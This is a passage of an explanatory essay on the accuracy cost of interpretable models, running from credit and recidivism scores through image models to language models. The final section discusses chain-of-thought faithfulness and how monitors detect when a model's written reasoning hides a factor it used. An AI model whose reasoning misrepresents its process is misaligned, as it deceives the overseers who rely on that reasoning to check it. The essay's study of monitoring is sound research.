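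Checking every tree would take far too long, so the algorithms discard them in bulk. Suppose the best tree so far misclassifies 22 percent of rows with eight leaves, for a total of 0.30. If another tree has six leaves and its finished branches already misclassify 25 percent of rows, its total will be at least 0.31 however the algorithm completes the rest, so the algorithm can discard it and every tree that would grow from it. In 2025 Rudin wrote that such methods find accurate sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even on large datasets, and that they can now list all the good ones. An expert could then pick the tree that makes the most sense to her. Some newer methods are faster because they use an opaque ensemble trained on the same data to guide the search.

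The same kind of search produces points-based scores like the lender's. RiskSLIM, which Rudin helped develop, searches for whole-number weights between −10 and 10 and penalizes each line in the score. Rounding the weights of a logistic regression is easier but tends to give a less accurate score. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to construct a score by hand.

### Recidivism, credit and 216 datasets

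Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years of release. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm called CORELS, which searches for rule lists much as the others search for trees, found it in under a minute. Rudin reports that on data from Broward County, Florida, the list's rates of true and false positives and negatives are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, though she doesn't print the rates. She adds that longer forms are more likely to contain mistakes. If staff mistype 1 percent of the entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

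However, COMPAS is a poor stand-in for an opaque model. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, people could probably interpret it if the company published the formula. The tie is therefore between a short public model and a longer secret one. Rudin also cites more relevant studies, in which standard and interpretable machine-learning methods were about equally accurate for many types of crime and several definitions of reoffending. This fits the theory, since chance strongly affects whether the police arrest someone again.

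According to Rudin, the interpretable models in the FICO competition performed no differently from the explained black boxes. The organisers had told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but her team entered an additive model instead, which won a separate prize. She reports that later experiments on FICO data also found no trade-off. Credit scoring is the field with the most consistent support for her claim, from Hoadley onwards, though much of that support comes from people with a stake in the claim.

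A much larger study, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), tested twelve interpretable methods on 216 real datasets from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, a public collection. Billa and colleagues count sixteen methods, nine for predicting numbers and seven for predicting a yes or a no, because four appear in both groups. None of the twelve is opaque, and the study used a random forest only to predict which interpretable method would perform best. They conclude that modern interpretable models can be "competitive", but without an opaque baseline their results can't show how large the accuracy gap is.

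They do show that the choice of interpretable model can matter a lot. On the 137 datasets with numerical outcomes, EBMs came first, followed by a method that searches for short equations, while plain linear models were at the bottom. Using linear regression as the interpretable model will therefore often exaggerate the accuracy gap. On the 79 yes-or-no datasets, EBMs had a slight lead, one method did badly, and the rest overlapped too much to rank. This is roughly what Rudin would expect when outcomes are noisy.

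The results for trees support Rudin less well. She describes "a world of difference" between a CART tree and an optimised one. Billa and colleagues found that optimal sparse trees were much smaller than ordinary ones but took about a hundred times as long to train and predicted slightly less well. They capped the ordinary trees at six levels of questions, so neither kind was very large. The lack of any gain in accuracy on these datasets weakens Rudin's complaint that Breiman underrated trees because CART was a poor way to grow them.

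*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviewed published studies that had tried both kinds of model on tables. In the earlier studies, neural networks had an advantage in AUC on datasets with more rows and columns. That advantage narrowed over time, and in recent years the size of the dataset no longer had a statistically significant effect. But for a long time neural networks were not the most accurate models for tables. Boosted trees generally outperform them, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes. Selbæk and Hammer's comparison of rebuilt models, which included tree ensembles, found a small gap in favour of the opaque models.

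### Tabular foundation models

The accuracy gap depends on both the best opaque model and the best readable one, and the best opaque models have improved since 2025. TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs, is a neural network pretrained on huge numbers of synthetic tables. The lender would give it the past applicants, their outcomes and the new applicants together, and it would return predictions in a single pass without further training. The latest version has 220 million parameters. It produces no formula for this lender's applicants that someone could try to read, because each prediction depends on both the general network and all 8,000 training rows.

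*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), the main public ranking, compared sixteen types of model, including EBMs, on 51 datasets and found that foundation models did best on the smaller ones. It ranks models by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a lead of 400 points means winning ten comparisons for every one lost. In May 2026, *TabPFN-3* claimed a lead of more than 200 points over every model outside its own family, or about three wins in four. In September, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* reported first place among 89 entries. Its strongest version won 96 percent of comparisons with the best model that wasn't a foundation model.

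These are the developer's own figures, and they count wins without measuring their size, so a model that was always better by 0.001 would win every time. In the studies that give sizes, the gains are moderate. *TabTune* (2025) reports a typical improvement over boosted trees of 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found an average score over 49 datasets of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees. The 95 percent interval for the difference was 0.010 to 0.047.

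Medical tables give a more mixed picture. These are six of the results in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026):

| Dataset | XGBoost | TabPFN-3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.828 | 0.842 | +0.014 |
| Heart disease | 0.885 | 0.901 | +0.016 |
| Breast cancer | 0.988 | 0.995 | +0.007 |
| SUPPORT2 (seriously ill patients) | 0.981 | 0.979 | −0.002 |
| MIMIC (intensive care) | 0.819 | 0.792 | −0.027 |
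| eICU (intensive care) | 0.792 | 0.759 | −0.033 |

The gains on diabetes and heart disease are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, but the losses on the intensive-care records are much larger than it.

In 2025 Rudin wrote that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems "because they can't". An average gain of 2 or 3 points over boosted trees is some evidence against this, but it doesn't refute her, because the averages include nearly noise-free tables, on which her theory allows large gains. A test of her claim would need to sort the datasets by how noisy their outcomes are and compare the gains. It would also need to include a good interpretable model, which most of these comparisons leave out.

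One study that included both kinds found a tie. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an EBM with nine other models at identifying people with heart disease from survey answers. The EBM scored 0.8430, against 0.8440 for TabICL, another foundation model, and 0.8439 for the best boosted trees. The researchers had decided beforehand to ignore differences below 0.005. The EBM took a tenth of a second to score 88,413 people, and TabICL took 19 minutes. The choice of model affected accuracy less than whether the table contained leaks, which are columns that give away the answer, such as a prescription that a patient gets only after the diagnosis. This is strong evidence, but only for one noisy medical task with a great many rows, and foundation models have done best on other kinds of task.

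On small tables, foundation models undercut one of the better arguments for readable models, that a restricted class can do better with little data. TabPFN is extremely flexible, but it was trained on a vast number of synthetic tables before being applied to the lender's, so it needs fewer rows to find a plausible pattern. *TabPFN* (2025), a guide to the model for statisticians, reports that it sometimes beat LASSO, a method for fitting short weighted sums, even on data that a short weighted sum had generated. In that case the true rule is itself a readable model at least as accurate as TabPFN, but LASSO didn't find it in the available data. So even where TabPFN beats today's interpretable methods, the pattern may still be one that people can read, and better interpretable methods might close the gap.

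Foundation models can also be made easier to inspect. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) replaced the last layer of such models so that every prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes. On 55 datasets, the altered models performed on par with existing ones. The lender could tell the applicant which past borrowers counted most in her case, based on the weights the model actually used. But the earlier layers, which determine which borrowers count as similar to her, are as opaque as before.

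### Which datasets, and whose features?

Both sides in this dispute rely on collections of datasets that may not represent real work. Erickson and colleagues reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They removed duplicates, images stored as tables, tasks with outcomes nobody would want to predict, and data with errors or leaks. Of the 196 datasets in one earlier benchmark, 13 met their criteria. They also left out tables in which the new cases come from a later period than the old ones. The lender is in this situation, since it learns from last year's applicants and lends to next year's. Prior Labs concedes that carefully tuned conventional neural networks still give the best results on such data, though these networks are no more readable than TabPFN.

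Researchers also choose how much effort to put into tuning each method. Rudin complains that journals reject papers that report small differences, which gives researchers a reason to tune their own method well and its rivals badly, making the gaps look large. People who develop interpretable models have the same incentive. The developers of one additive model reported that it could outperform EBMs, but Billa and colleagues found the opposite. They attribute the earlier result to a test that didn't let the EBMs use any pairs of columns.

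Averages can hide the cases that matter most. In the six medical tables above, XGBoost and TabPFN-3 differ by less than half a point on average, but by more than 3 points on one table. Similarly, if interpretable models trail by an average of one point over 20 tasks, they might lose one point on each, or tie on 19 and lose 20 points on the last. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* predicts that additive models will lose most where the outcome depends on combinations of many columns. A small average gap doesn't help someone with such a task, and these tasks are also the more interesting ones for judging whether the trade-off is permanent.

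The most fundamental objection to Rudin's claim is that it requires meaningful features, which someone has to create. "Any account ever 60 or more days late" condenses years of monthly records into one yes or no, and credit analysts spent decades learning which summaries of that kind predict default. Hoadley's characteristics and the columns in the FICO data came from the same tradition. When a four-line score ties with 500 trees on such a table, part of the reason may be that experts had already done the complicated part of the work. Rudin wouldn't deny this, since she regards building good features as part of the analyst's job, but it limits what the ties can establish. A lender that started from every transaction in an applicant's bank account could pay people to turn the transactions into meaningful columns, or let a network find its own summaries. A fair test would compare these two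 processes from start to finish, but most studies of tables start after the columns exist.

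## Interpretable models for images

Rudin's claim that interpretable models seldom lose accuracy is about tables whose columns already mean something. A photograph has only pixels, and a single pixel means nothing to a person. An interpretable model for images therefore has to start by finding parts that people can name or recognise, usually with a neural network. Concept bottleneck models predict a list of human concepts and then work out the answer from that list alone. Prototype networks compare patches of a new image with example patches from the training images.

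### Predicting the concepts first

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, graded knee X-rays for arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. For each X-ray in the training data they had radiologists' scores for ten signs of disease, such as bone spurs and a narrowed gap between the bones. Their model has two stages:

1. A neural network turns the pixels into ten scores, one for each sign.
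2. A smaller model calculates the grade from those ten scores, without access to the image.

Suppose the second stage is the following sum (the numbers are invented):

grade = 0.1 + 0.6 × narrowing + 0.5 × bone spurs.

If the first stage gives an X-ray 1 for narrowing and 2 for bone spurs, the grade is 1.7. A radiologist who sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the scan can change the spur score to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.7. With an ordinary network, she could reject the grade but not correct the mistake behind it.

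Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted scores with the ones radiologists had recorded. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

Analysts can train the two stages separately or jointly. Joint training minimises

error on the label + λ × error on the concepts.

A large λ keeps the scores close to the human labels. A small one lets them drift towards whatever predicts the answer best. Koh and colleagues tried these options on the X-rays and on a standard collection of 11,788 bird photographs, with 200 species and 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour:

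| Model | Knees: typical error in grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Bottleneck, trained jointly | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Bottleneck, concepts first and then the label | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Bottleneck, stages trained independently | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on knee images, but reduced it by 2 to 7 percentage points on bird images. This is probably because radiologists use those same ten signs to assign the grade, so little else affects it, whereas nobody defines a bird species by 112 attributes. The knee model also needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network, which is consistent with a restricted model having less to learn.

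However, a person can follow only part of these models. The radiologist can check the score for bone spurs, but not how the first stage got it from the pixels. In the knee model, even the second stage was a small neural network. Koh and colleagues found that corrections helped less when they replaced this network with a weighted sum, but couldn't explain why.

### Comparing patches with examples

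A prototype network doesn't need anyone to label concepts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet, which learns from photographs labelled only with the species. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) sets out how it classifies a bird:

1. A neural network turns the photograph into a grid of patches, each described by a list of numbers.
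2. The model measures the distance between every patch and every prototype, which is a similar list of numbers taken from a patch of a training photograph.
3. It turns the distances into similarity scores, with a higher score for a closer match.
4. It multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results for each species, and converts the totals into probabilities.

The explanation might be that the bird is a clay-colored sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of clay-colored sparrows in the training photographs. Rudin says the explanation is real because these comparisons produce the prediction, but that such networks are harder to train than ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues reported that ProtoPNet's accuracy was comparable to that of the same kind of network without prototypes. They had to combine several ProtoPNets to match some of the best deep networks of the time,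 and people then have several sets of prototypes to inspect.

A person who sees two matching patches doesn't know whether colour, shape or texture made them match. *This Looks Like That, Because ...* therefore adds an explanation of each prototype after training, even though the model was designed not to need post-hoc explanation. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) instead show several patches for each prototype, and report that accuracy stays comparable. If all the patches are the same shade of blue, the viewer can guess that colour made them match.

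### The gap on standard image collections

Few image collections come with radiologists' notes, so developers now often get the concepts from a language model. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) used lists of concepts that GPT-3 had generated from the class names. A vision-language model, which has learned to match pictures with text, then scored how well each concept fitted each image. They trained the bottleneck to predict those scores from the output of an encoder, a pretrained network that turns an image into a long list of numbers.

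Their opaque baseline was a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the encoder's numbers with no concepts in between. These are some of the results, in percent correct:

| Images | Encoder | Concept scores from | Bottleneck | Linear probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kinds of object (ImageNet100) | ResNet-50 | SAIL | 85.5 | 91.3 | 5.8 |
| The same | ResNet-50 | SigLIP | 90.1 | 91.3 | 1.2 |
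| The same | Perception Encoder | SigLIP | 96.1 | 96.6 | 0.4 |
| 365 kinds of scene (Places365) | ResNet-50 | SAIL | 35.4 | 47.3 | 11.9 |

Better components nearly closed the accuracy gap between the bottleneck and the opaque probe on objects, but the gap on scenes was still large with the older encoder. A bottleneck on the newer Perception Encoder reached 54.6 percent on scenes, which beats the older encoder's opaque probe. That comparison favours the bottleneck, because the probe would presumably improve with a better encoder too. A linear probe on the same encoder isolates the accuracy lost to the bottleneck, but it is a modest baseline, and the best opaque model might be more accurate.

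More worryingly, Tapli and colleagues also found that a common type of bottleneck still got more than 85 percent of the objects right when they replaced the concepts with random strings such as "hboxpfschan". Terms from Roman law also worked. In this type of bottleneck, the concept scores are weighted sums of the encoder's outputs, and the label is a weighted sum of the concept scores. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum of the original values, so with enough concepts the model can reproduce the linear probe whatever the concepts are called.

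Adding a non-linear step between the encoder and the concepts made accuracy depend on the concept names, and replacing the names with random strings then lowered it by about 25 points. The model was still right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for guessing among 100 classes.

### Leakage

Leakage is information in a concept score that the concept's name doesn't cover. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a person is male and whose score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team. A score can hold this extra information because it can take many values. Two people might both count as young, with scores of 0.91 and 0.97, and the second stage can learn that the difference means something else.

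*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as any accuracy above the best achievable with the true concepts. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues estimated that limit for the bird photographs by giving several classifiers the attributes a person had recorded for each photograph, but not the photograph itself. The best classifier named the right species 37.5 percent of the time, while a standard concept bottleneck model reached 72.6 percent.

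The 35-point difference may not all be leakage. A single crowdworker labelled each photograph, and some of the labels are wrong. A score can also legitimately express how curved a beak is, while the label records only whether it is curved. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37 percent as a rough reference, not a ceiling.

They have other evidence that much of the difference comes from information other than the attributes visible in each photograph. To reduce noise, Koh and colleagues had given every photograph of a species the same attributes, by majority vote. A network can then learn to recognise the species and fill in its usual attributes, including the leg colour of a bird whose legs are out of sight. These species-level labels agree with the labels for individual photographs only 82 percent of the time. Koh and colleagues' models matched the species-level labels about 97 percent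 of the time, which they could hardly have done using only what each photograph showed.

Saralajew and colleagues then built a model in which each concept score could depend only on a patch 33 pixels wide. The accuracy they could recover from the scores fell from 72 to 43 percent, so most of the extra information had come from elsewhere in the picture. Even these local scores often relied on the wrong part of the bird. When the researchers trained the model on species-level labels, its scores for the body, wings and tail mostly depended on the head, which helps tell species apart.

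This undermines corrections as well as explanations. If the score for "curved beak" mainly tracks the species, someone who looks at the beak and changes the score gives the second stage information she didn't intend to give. Saralajew and colleagues didn't test corrections directly, but Koh and colleagues had already found that, with a small enough λ, replacing the knee model's scores with the true ones slightly *increased* its error.

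### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedies restrict what the scores can carry. Each row here compares two versions of a model within one study of the bird photographs:

| Remedy | Study | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the concepts first, without the species | Koh and colleagues | 80.1% | 75.7% |
| Label each photograph separately | Saralajew and colleagues | 72.6% | 58.2% |
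| Round scores to yes or no (separate labels) | Saralajew and colleagues | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Round scores to yes or no (species-level labels) | Saralajew and colleagues | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Limit each score to a small patch | Saralajew and colleagues | 72.1% | 42.8% |

With species-level labels, rounding barely reduces accuracy because it does almost nothing to prevent leakage. A list of 112 yes-or-no answers is enough to identify the species, so the network can still recognise the bird first and fill in the list afterwards. Using small patches reduces accuracy the most, but part of that loss is unrelated to leakage, since some genuine concepts, such as the bird's shape, don't fit in a small patch.

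Other remedies preserve accuracy by passing more information to the second stage. A concept embedding model attaches a list of unnamed numbers to each concept, and in Saralajew and colleagues' tests one predicted the species with 76.9 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 69.7 percent when they used only the model's visible concept scores, so about 7 points depended on numbers that the user never sees. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that such models may be even less interpretable than ordinary concept bottleneck models.

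*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists energy-based models as a way to reduce leakage and improve predictions. These models score how well an image, a set of concepts and a label fit together. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found almost no leakage in one such model, but this was because the model predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so the prediction didn't rely on extra information hidden in them. A low leakage score therefore doesn't prove that the concepts explain the prediction.

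Tapli and colleagues recovered some accuracy by training their bottleneck to imitate the linear probe, which raised accuracy on the objects from 82.3 to 85.5 percent. They say nobody has yet checked how much the resulting models leak, so the models' small accuracy gaps may overstate the success.

Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), argues that when a list of concepts is incomplete, a model may need some leakage to be accurate and to respond well to corrections. That is reasonable if accuracy is the goal, but the extra accuracy comes from something the concepts don't explain. A more complete list, like the one radiologists already had for knees, is a better remedy. It requires more labelling but doesn't reduce accuracy, provided that people have names for the features that matter.

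### Mirai and AsymMirai

People have no complete list of the features that predict breast cancer risk. Mirai is a neural network that predicts a woman's risk over the next five years from the four standard mammogram images, two of each breast. Its developers trained it on images from 56,786 patients. An encoder processes each image, and a second network, a transformer, combines the results in a way nobody can follow.

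Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, found a clue to how it works. They replaced the images of one breast with mirror images of the other, and Mirai then predicted low risk even for women with visible lesions. It was evidently relying on differences between the two breasts. So they kept Mirai's encoder and replaced the rest with a simple calculation:

1. Line up the left and right breasts and measure how much the encoder's output differs at each location.
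2. In each of the two views, find the small window where the difference is greatest.
3. Average the two largest differences to get the risk score.

A radiologist can see the window as a red box on the mammogram. Donnelly and colleagues compared the two models on women from a dataset collected at Emory University:

| Years ahead | Mirai's AUC | AsymMirai's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
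| 5 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

They call the loss slight and point out that the confidence intervals overlap. But both models scored the same women, and a direct comparison found a statistically significant difference at every horizon. For every 1,000 pairs of women in which one develops cancer and the other doesn't, AsymMirai would rank about 50 more pairs in the wrong order than Mirai at five years. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* reports a separate study in which Mirai had a five-year AUC of 0.67, against 0.61 for Tyrer-Cuzick, a standard clinical risk model. The patients were different, so the comparison is rough, but an AUC loss of 0.05 could be most of what Mirai adds to existing clinical practice.

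In return, the radiologist can sometimes see that a score is wrong. For one woman, the red box marked a difference that existed only because one image had left out her breast implant. Mirai had correctly given her a low risk. Mirai gave misleadingly high scores to two other women whom AsymMirai also misjudged, and a radiologist could not have noticed those errors from Mirai's scores alone.

The box can also indicate when to trust the score. AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.92 among the 183 women whose box stayed in nearly the same place from one screening to the next. This result is promising but uncertain, because the group was small and had unusually few cancers. The article also doesn't report Mirai's AUC for these women, who may simply have been easier to classify.

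AsymMirai isn't fully interpretable either. The box shows where the breasts differ, but the encoder that determines what counts as a difference is as opaque as before. AsymMirai also doesn't fully explain Mirai. The correlation between their scores is about 0.7, so asymmetry accounts for only about half of the variation in Mirai's scores.

Later researchers have mostly used the asymmetry calculation as a component. *VMRA-MaR* (2025) builds it into a larger network that also tracks changes between screenings. *Mammo-FM* (Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) connects it to a new encoder trained on mammograms and radiologists' reports, so that the system can highlight the sentences in a report that match the tissue behind a score. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* instead used Mirai's risk scores to choose patients for a clinical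 study.

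## What interpretability costs in language models

Mirai turns four images into one number, but a language model predicts one token (a word or part of a word) after another, and people use it to write programs, answer questions and do much else. Accuracy on a single task doesn't cover all these uses, so researchers talk about capability. They measure it with scores on many benchmarks or with the model's loss. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a 50 percent chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it a 60 percent chance has a loss of 0.51.

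Nobody has published a readable language model that performs nearly as well as the best opaque ones, so the open question is whether the gap is closing. Some researchers build models that people can read, some study the internals of ordinary models, and others rely on the reasoning that newer models write out before they answer.

### Removing most of the connections

In an ordinary language model, each neuron connects to many others and responds to a mixture of things that matches no human concept. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that the network packs many concepts into overlapping groups of neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent this by training transformers, the standard networks for language, with almost all of their weights (the strengths of the connections) set to zero, which removes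 those connections.

After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. They began with full tables and gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. With so few connections per neuron, a model can't easily spread a concept across many neurons.

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues gave the models 20 small tasks in Python code, each with two possible continuations. In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they froze as many parts of the network as they could at their average values while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, which means giving the right continuation a probability of about 86 percent. The remaining connections form a circuit, and the readability score is the typical number of connections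 per circuit. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

The circuit that chooses the closing quotation mark has nine connections. One signal marks where the opening quotation mark is, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the network copies the second signal from the marked position, and that signal determines the closing mark.

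Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a mistake. One model detects whether it is inside a nested list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. If that is right, a long enough list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar capability. A successful prediction is much better evidence than a plausible description of what the neurons do. But Gao and colleagues interpreted circuits for only three tasks, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. They also accept that people can't always understand a small circuit.

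*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights instead of circuits. It found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues found that setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse, which is the familiar trade-off. But when they made the network wider and kept the number of non-zero weights the same, the predictions improved and the circuits shrank. So for small models the trade-off isn't fixed, and a bigger network can be both more capable and easier to read. The improvement stalled at tens of millions of non-zero weights, compared with billions in ordinary language models, and beyond that point they struggled to keep the circuits readable.

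A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same capability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues see plenty of room for improvement but think that networks of this kind are unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones. The number of connections at a given loss is falling, but the computation needed for readable models remains prohibitive. Gao and colleagues also raise the possibility that highly capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case even unlimited computing power wouldn't make the circuits readable.

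### Concept bottlenecks for text

The other way to build a readable language model is to make its predictions pass through named concepts, as the bird and knee models did. This is harder for text because no list of concepts covers everything people write about. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models lose performance when they can use only named concepts, and that developers add a channel without named concepts to recover it. *Concept Layers* (2025) reports that inserting concepts into an existing language model maintains its performance.

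The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that a company called Guide Labs trained from scratch. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they got the concepts. They extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents, merged these into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained a program to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. Steerling-8B then calculates a score for every possible next token *y* as

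score(*y*) = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

The model learned the unnamed concepts without labels, and there are about three times as many of them as named ones. The remainder is whatever neither kind of concept captures. Each part is an exact share of the score, so nobody has to estimate it afterwards.

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts contribute 87.6 percent of the score in Steerling-8B, but this figure counts unnamed concepts along with named ones. In an invented example, the score for "mortgage" is 8, of which 4 comes from named concepts such as "consumer credit", 3 from unnamed concepts and 1 from the remainder. The concepts would contribute 87.5 percent, but a person could describe only half of the score in words. The percentage would be the same if named concepts supplied only a tenth of the score and unnamed concepts made up the difference. Madsen and colleagues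 kept the remainder because they found that removing it reduced capability too much. The network that determines which concepts are present is also an opaque transformer.

Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the concepts, over a thousandfold range of computing power, to measure how the concepts affect performance. They conclude that the concepts make performance worse by a small, fixed offset that doesn't grow with scale. But their fitted curves don't quite match a fixed offset. Among models that write one token at a time, each tenfold increase in computation reduced the loss by about 13 percent without concepts and 15 percent with them. If those trends continued, the models with concepts would eventually overtake the others. Madsen and colleagues offer a more likely explanation: the smallest models with concepts do unusually badly because the concept list takes up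 most of their parameters. The list accounts for about 89 percent of the parameters in a model with 10 million, but only 4 percent in Steerling-8B. The relative burden therefore shrinks with size, but results from such small models can't reliably show how much of it remains at 8 billion parameters.

At full size they compared Steerling-8B with other companies' models, not with an opaque twin:

| Model | Average of seven benchmarks | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
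|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

Steerling-8B scores about 6 points below the average of the other models and almost 16 below the best. Every other model used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, which could account for much of the difference. Madsen and colleagues also made ordinary mistakes, such as hiding too much of the text during training and including too little mathematics and code. The comparison shows that a model of this kind can be useful, but not how much of the gap is due to the concepts. All of these models are far less capable than the best ones of 2026.

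Readability improved with scale on all four of Guide Labs' measures. On one, another language model judged whether the words that a concept promotes match its name, and Steerling-8B scored 3.77 out of 5. A harder test is to strengthen a concept and see whether the text changes to match, much as the radiologist corrected the score for bone spurs. In the first version, about a third of the concepts never changed the text as intended, at any strength the researchers tried. After extra training, strengthening a concept scored 1.148 out of 2 on a combined measure of relevance and fluency. Putting the concept's name and description in the prompt, which is possible with any opaque model, had already scored 1.156 with the earlier version.

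### Looking inside an ordinary model

If people keep the opaque model and study its insides, they lose no capability. What they may lose is fidelity, as with the lender's formula for its 500 trees. Circuit tracing, which researchers at Anthropic published in 2025, works roughly like this:

1. Train a substitute for parts of the network that does nearly the same calculation with a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.
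2. Label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.
3. For one prompt, calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.
4. Discard the weak contributions and draw the rest as a graph.

A person can then read a chain of labelled steps from the prompt to the answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike their own sparse networks, the method works on commercial models and for many kinds of behaviour. They also point out that it doesn't fully explain attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens a transformer uses. The general connections between features are noisy, so researchers need a new graph for every prompt. And because the graph describes the substitute, some of what people see in it may come from the substitute rather than the model.

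A more complete circuit is often too big to read. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier method that could explain a model's behaviour only with thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections. Rudin's dilemma about faithful explanations also applies here. Circuit tracing avoids it by explaining one prompt at a time and leaving things out.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) studies the part of a model's calculation that is easiest to put into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this part to the small share of human brain activity that a person can describe and use in deliberate thought. The researchers' tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how changes in the model's internal activity affect what it eventually writes, averaged over many contexts (Bownds, *Do Language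 Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). Suppose strengthening a pattern of activity by one unit raises the score of the word "bridge" by 3 in one context and by 1 in another. The average effect is 2, and if that is larger than the average effect on other words, the lens labels the pattern "bridge".

This has an advantage over labelling a feature by the texts that activate it, because the label depends on how the pattern affects the output. But an average can be wrong about a single case, and the refused applicant would want to know about hers. More fundamentally, Gurnee and colleagues' account implies that most processing happens outside this readable part. If so, even a perfect description of that part would be only a partial account of the model.

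### The reasoning that a model writes

Since about 2024, developers have trained models to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like an ideal explanation because it is in plain language and the model produces it anyway. Writing it also improves the answers, so here readability and capability seem to support each other.

A language model's written reasoning may be a false account of how it reached its answer. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects the real process. Nobody can observe that process in full, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They might ask the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint at the answer. If the hint changes the model's choice but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer.

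Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI chose an easier target than faithfulness. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, they define monitorability as how well a monitor, usually another language model, can predict a particular fact about a model's behaviour from what the model writes. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) also distinguishes monitorability from faithfulness. If the lender used a language model to assess applicants, a monitor might reliably detect from the reasoning whether the model had relied on a postcode, even if the rest of the reasoning misdescribed how the model weighed the late payment and the balances. That would satisfy an auditor looking for one forbidden factor, but not an applicant who wanted the reasons for her refusal.

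Guan and colleagues score monitorability as

(share of real cases that the monitor detects) × (share of innocent cases that it clears).

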